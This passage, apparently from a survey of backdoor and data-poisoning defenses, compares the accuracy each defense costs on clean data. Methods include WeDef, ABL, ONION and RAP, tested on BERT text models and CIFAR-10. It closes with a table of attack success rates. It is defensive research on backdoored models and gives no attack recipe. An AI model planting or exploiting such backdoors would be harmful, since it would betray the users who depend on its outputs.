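Pu and colleagues describe the accuracy loss of Mellivora Capensis as negligible, but their published figures don't support this for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 70.2%. In the same test, plain fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images also lowered accuracy by 26 points, far more than training on correctly labelled images should. Perhaps the defended and undefended models differed in some way besides the defense.

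### Data that nobody poisoned

A defender usually doesn't know whether an attack has taken place. If $q$ is the chance that the data are poisoned, $c_0$ the accuracy lost on unpoisoned data and $c_1$ the accuracy lost under attack, the expected cost is

$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1$$

In its original tests on CIFAR-10, ABL was 4.3 points less accurate under attack than a never-attacked model, and it lost 0.7 points on unpoisoned data. A defender who expects one dataset in 20 to be poisoned can therefore expect an average loss of about 0.9 points, most of it from the unpoisoned datasets.

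Other methods lost similar amounts of accuracy on unpoisoned data: 0.4 points for CUBE on SST-2, about one point for SEAM and 2.8 points for the self-supervised relabelling of Wang and colleagues. Filters that screen each input can reduce accuracy much more. On unpoisoned BERT models, Cui and colleagues measured a drop from 91.1% to 86.8% with ONION and to 45.7% with RAP, which rejected many clean snippets.

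The main tests of WeDef all involve an attack, but its design suggests what would happen without one. The weak classifier would still disagree with the labels on 2,000 of the 10,000 film reviews, and all 2,000 labels would be correct. Refinement would recover some of these reviews, and the poison detector would then train to separate the rest from the reviews whose labels matched the classifier's predictions. With no trigger in the data, the two groups would differ mainly in how hard they were for the weak classifier, so the detector might learn to reject difficult reviews. WeDef could then lose more accuracy on clean data than on poisoned data, though this is only a prediction.

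### Trusted data and computing time

A method can also preserve accuracy by using clean data supplied by the defender. The fine-tuning defenses in *BackdoorBench* receive clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, while ABL and DBD receive none. Even methods that seem to need no clean data can rely on trusted labels. Jin and colleagues, for instance, used held-out, correctly labelled data to set ONION's threshold.

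Jin and colleagues don't report running times, but the film reviews allow an estimate. If refinement moves nothing, the detectors' training data consist of 2,300 set-aside reviews and 4,600 others. Each of the five detectors trains on four fifths of these, for a total of 27,600 reviews per pass, and the final classifier trains on about 7,700 more. Ordinary training would use 10,000. WeDef therefore needs up to three and a half times the work of ordinary training, plus the weak classifier. HARVEY took about twice as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam's audit took only 8% longer.

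### The methods side by side

The table gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, averaged over several attacks unless it shows a range or names one attack. The figures for DBD and ABL come from other groups' reruns. The datasets, networks and triggers differ between rows, so a gap of a point or two means little.

| Method | Tested on | Change in clean accuracy | ASR with defense | Compared with | What the defender needs besides the training data |
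|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeDef with XClass | Three text datasets | −0.7 | 11.9% | Clean-only | Class names, pretrained BERT |
| WeDef with TwoSeeds | Three text datasets | −1.6 | 39.2% | Clean-only | Two seed words per class, pretrained BERT |
| CUBE | SST-2 | +0.4 | 27.0% | Clean-only | Pretrained BERT |
| LABOR | IMDb, one attack | −1.7 | 7.8% | Undefended | A person to read up to 40 reviews |
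| Honeypot | IMDb | 0 to −1 | 5.6–22.7% | Undefended | Pretrained RoBERTa |
| P2P | AG News | −0.9 | 1.1% | Undefended | Preferably some clean examples |
| Stamping | CIFAR-10 | −1.6 | 0.5% | Undefended | A detector and a source of pseudo-labels |
| Self-supervised relabelling | CIFAR-10 | −2.1 to −3.2 | 1.3–4.9% | Never-attacked | Nothing |
| Mellivora Capensis, before relabelling | CIFAR-10 | −2.0 | 0.5% | Undefended | Nothing |
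| DBD | CIFAR-10 | −2.7 | 17.0% | Undefended | Nothing |
| ASD | CIFAR-10 | −0.9 | 1.1% | Undefended | Ten clean images per class |
| ABL | CIFAR-10 | −5.2 | 11.9% | Undefended | Nothing |
| HARVEY | CIFAR-10 | −0.3 | 0.8% | Undefended | Nothing |
| Class-average audit | CIFAR-10, dog to cat | +2.6 | 24.3% | Undefended | A public image encoder |
| Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10, BadNets | −0.4 | 3.9% | Undefended | 2,000 clean images |
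| SEAM | Three image datasets | −0.4 to −2.4 | Up to 3.7% | Undefended | Clean data equal to 10% of the training set |
| NT-ML | CIFAR-10 | −3.1 | 3.3% | Undefended | Clean data equal to 5% of the training set |
| DARCY, five trapdoors | Four text datasets | About −0.4 (F1) | Not applicable | Same classifier without trapdoors | A detector that stays secret |
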